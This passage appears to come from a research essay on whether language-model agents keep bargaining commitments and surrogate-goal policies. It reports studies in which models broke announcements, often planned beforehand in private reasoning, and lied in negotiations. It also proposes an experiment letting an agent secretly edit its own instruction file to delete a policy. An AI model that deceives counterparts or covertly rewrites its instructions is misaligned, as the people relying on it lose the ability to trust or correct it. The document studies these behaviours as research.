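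In the games where models broke their announcements most often, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the private plans the models wrote before announcing. These plans may not reveal how the models actually decided. A model that plans to break its word before giving it has no commitment to abandon. Cases where the plan and the announcement agree but the final action differs are more relevant. GPT-5.2 did this in 27.9% of trials of the volunteer game, where only 4.5% of its breaches were premeditated. It had seen the other announcements before acting, so it may have reconsidered once someone else seemed likely to volunteer. This would resemble an agent abandoning a bargaining commitment after learning what its opponent has done.

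Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, kept its announcements more often after the first round of the diners' game. It broke all of them in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. The model may have learned that honesty brought higher payoffs, although Shi and colleagues caution that it may only have been responding to the prompt. The result is evidence that repeated dealings can make announcements more reliable, but not that a model would keep its word in the last round or in a single encounter.

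Neither of these experiments included threats, so they can't show whether an agent would carry out a threat at a loss after the target refused. *PieArena* (2026), another study of negotiation, measured lying instead and reports rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lying about one's position is different from dropping a commitment, but a counterpart that knows an agent lies has less reason to believe its promises or threats.

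*Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that a model can't keep because it lacks the necessary abilities in its current deployment. For example, a model with no memory between conversations might promise a partner never to threaten them. The next conversation would begin without any record of the promise, and the model would break it without having changed its mind.

### Whether counterparts would notice

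*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) provides some evidence on whether other parties would notice a dropped commitment. It describes repeated negotiations in which models score how much they trust each other and carry the scores into the next game. The models identify a covert adversary within a few games, but they don't always use this knowledge to reach better agreements.

Identifying an adversary within a few games would be soon enough to protect a long-running venture from small threats, but too late if the first threat was very harmful. An agent that drops its commitment halfway through may also be harder to identify than one that was an adversary from the start, because it has built up a good record.

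When Shi and colleagues mixed models from different companies, some treated each other's announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A threatener in such a group might treat a target's surrogate goal as non-binding, even if the target would honour it.

### What models say about decision theory

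A model's views on decision theory might help predict whether it would keep a policy even when doing so left it worse off. The experiment with Kimi K2.6 showed that training can change those views, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda refers to a 2025 dataset for rating reasoning about decision theory. Such tests can show whether a model understands why refusing a threat may be the best policy, but not whether it would refuse when a threatener was about to act.

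Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that a model can't strategically pursue misaligned goals unless its preferences influence its behaviour. Likewise, a model can't deliberately keep a commitment unless the commitment influences its behaviour.

### An experiment that offers a way out

None of these experiments lets a model drop a bargaining commitment it has adopted. An experiment that did could reuse the threat scenarios of Oesterheld and colleagues.

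The agent would keep its standing instructions in a file that it could edit. Each new session would start from the latest version, so editing the file would create a successor. The researchers would write a surrogate policy into the file, telling the agent to concede with 60% probability and to decide each case by a random draw. Another model would then make a surrogate threat. The agent could follow the draw, ignore it or rewrite the file before responding.

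The three ways of judging a commitment predict different behaviour, assuming that the threatener carries out every refused threat and can't see the edit:

| Result of the draw | Judges by U after the threat | Judges by U+V after the threat | Follows the policy it started with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | Refuses, and may delete the policy | Concedes | Concedes |
| Refuse | Refuses | Concedes anyway | Refuses |

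Both rows are needed to tell the agents apart. An agent that follows its policy behaves like one that has come to dread burnt money when the draw is "concede", and like one that cares only about U when the draw is "refuse".

An experiment could test the argument for deletion by offering the agent the edit before any threat is made. If the edit is secret, an agent that judges by U should delete the policy, and one that judges by U+V should keep it. If a threatener would notice the edit and return to the default threat, the agent that judges by U should keep the policy, and the one that judges by U+V should have no preference.

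The researchers would also need to let the agent edit something unrelated, such as the format of its messages. Without this control, they couldn't distinguish an agent that values its commitment from one that never changes its instructions. In some trials, they should tell the agent that it may make any change it likes, since otherwise it might keep the commitment out of obedience.

For a commitment that comes from training, the agent could choose which of two fine-tuned versions handles the next session, one that takes burnt money seriously or one that doesn't. It should first see examples of each version's behavior, because its choice would mean little if it couldn't foresee the result.

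An agent might also leave the policy in the file and bargain harder in other ways, as the merchant did in Kovarik's example. *LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, proposes an index of how rigidly a negotiator makes concessions, which could help detect such a change in negotiations with several rounds of offers. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring directly how much other agents can extract with surrogate threats and with default threats.

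Finally, the experimenters should tell some threateners that the target can edit its file. If those threateners switch to default threats, the surrogate goal will have failed even if no target deletes it.
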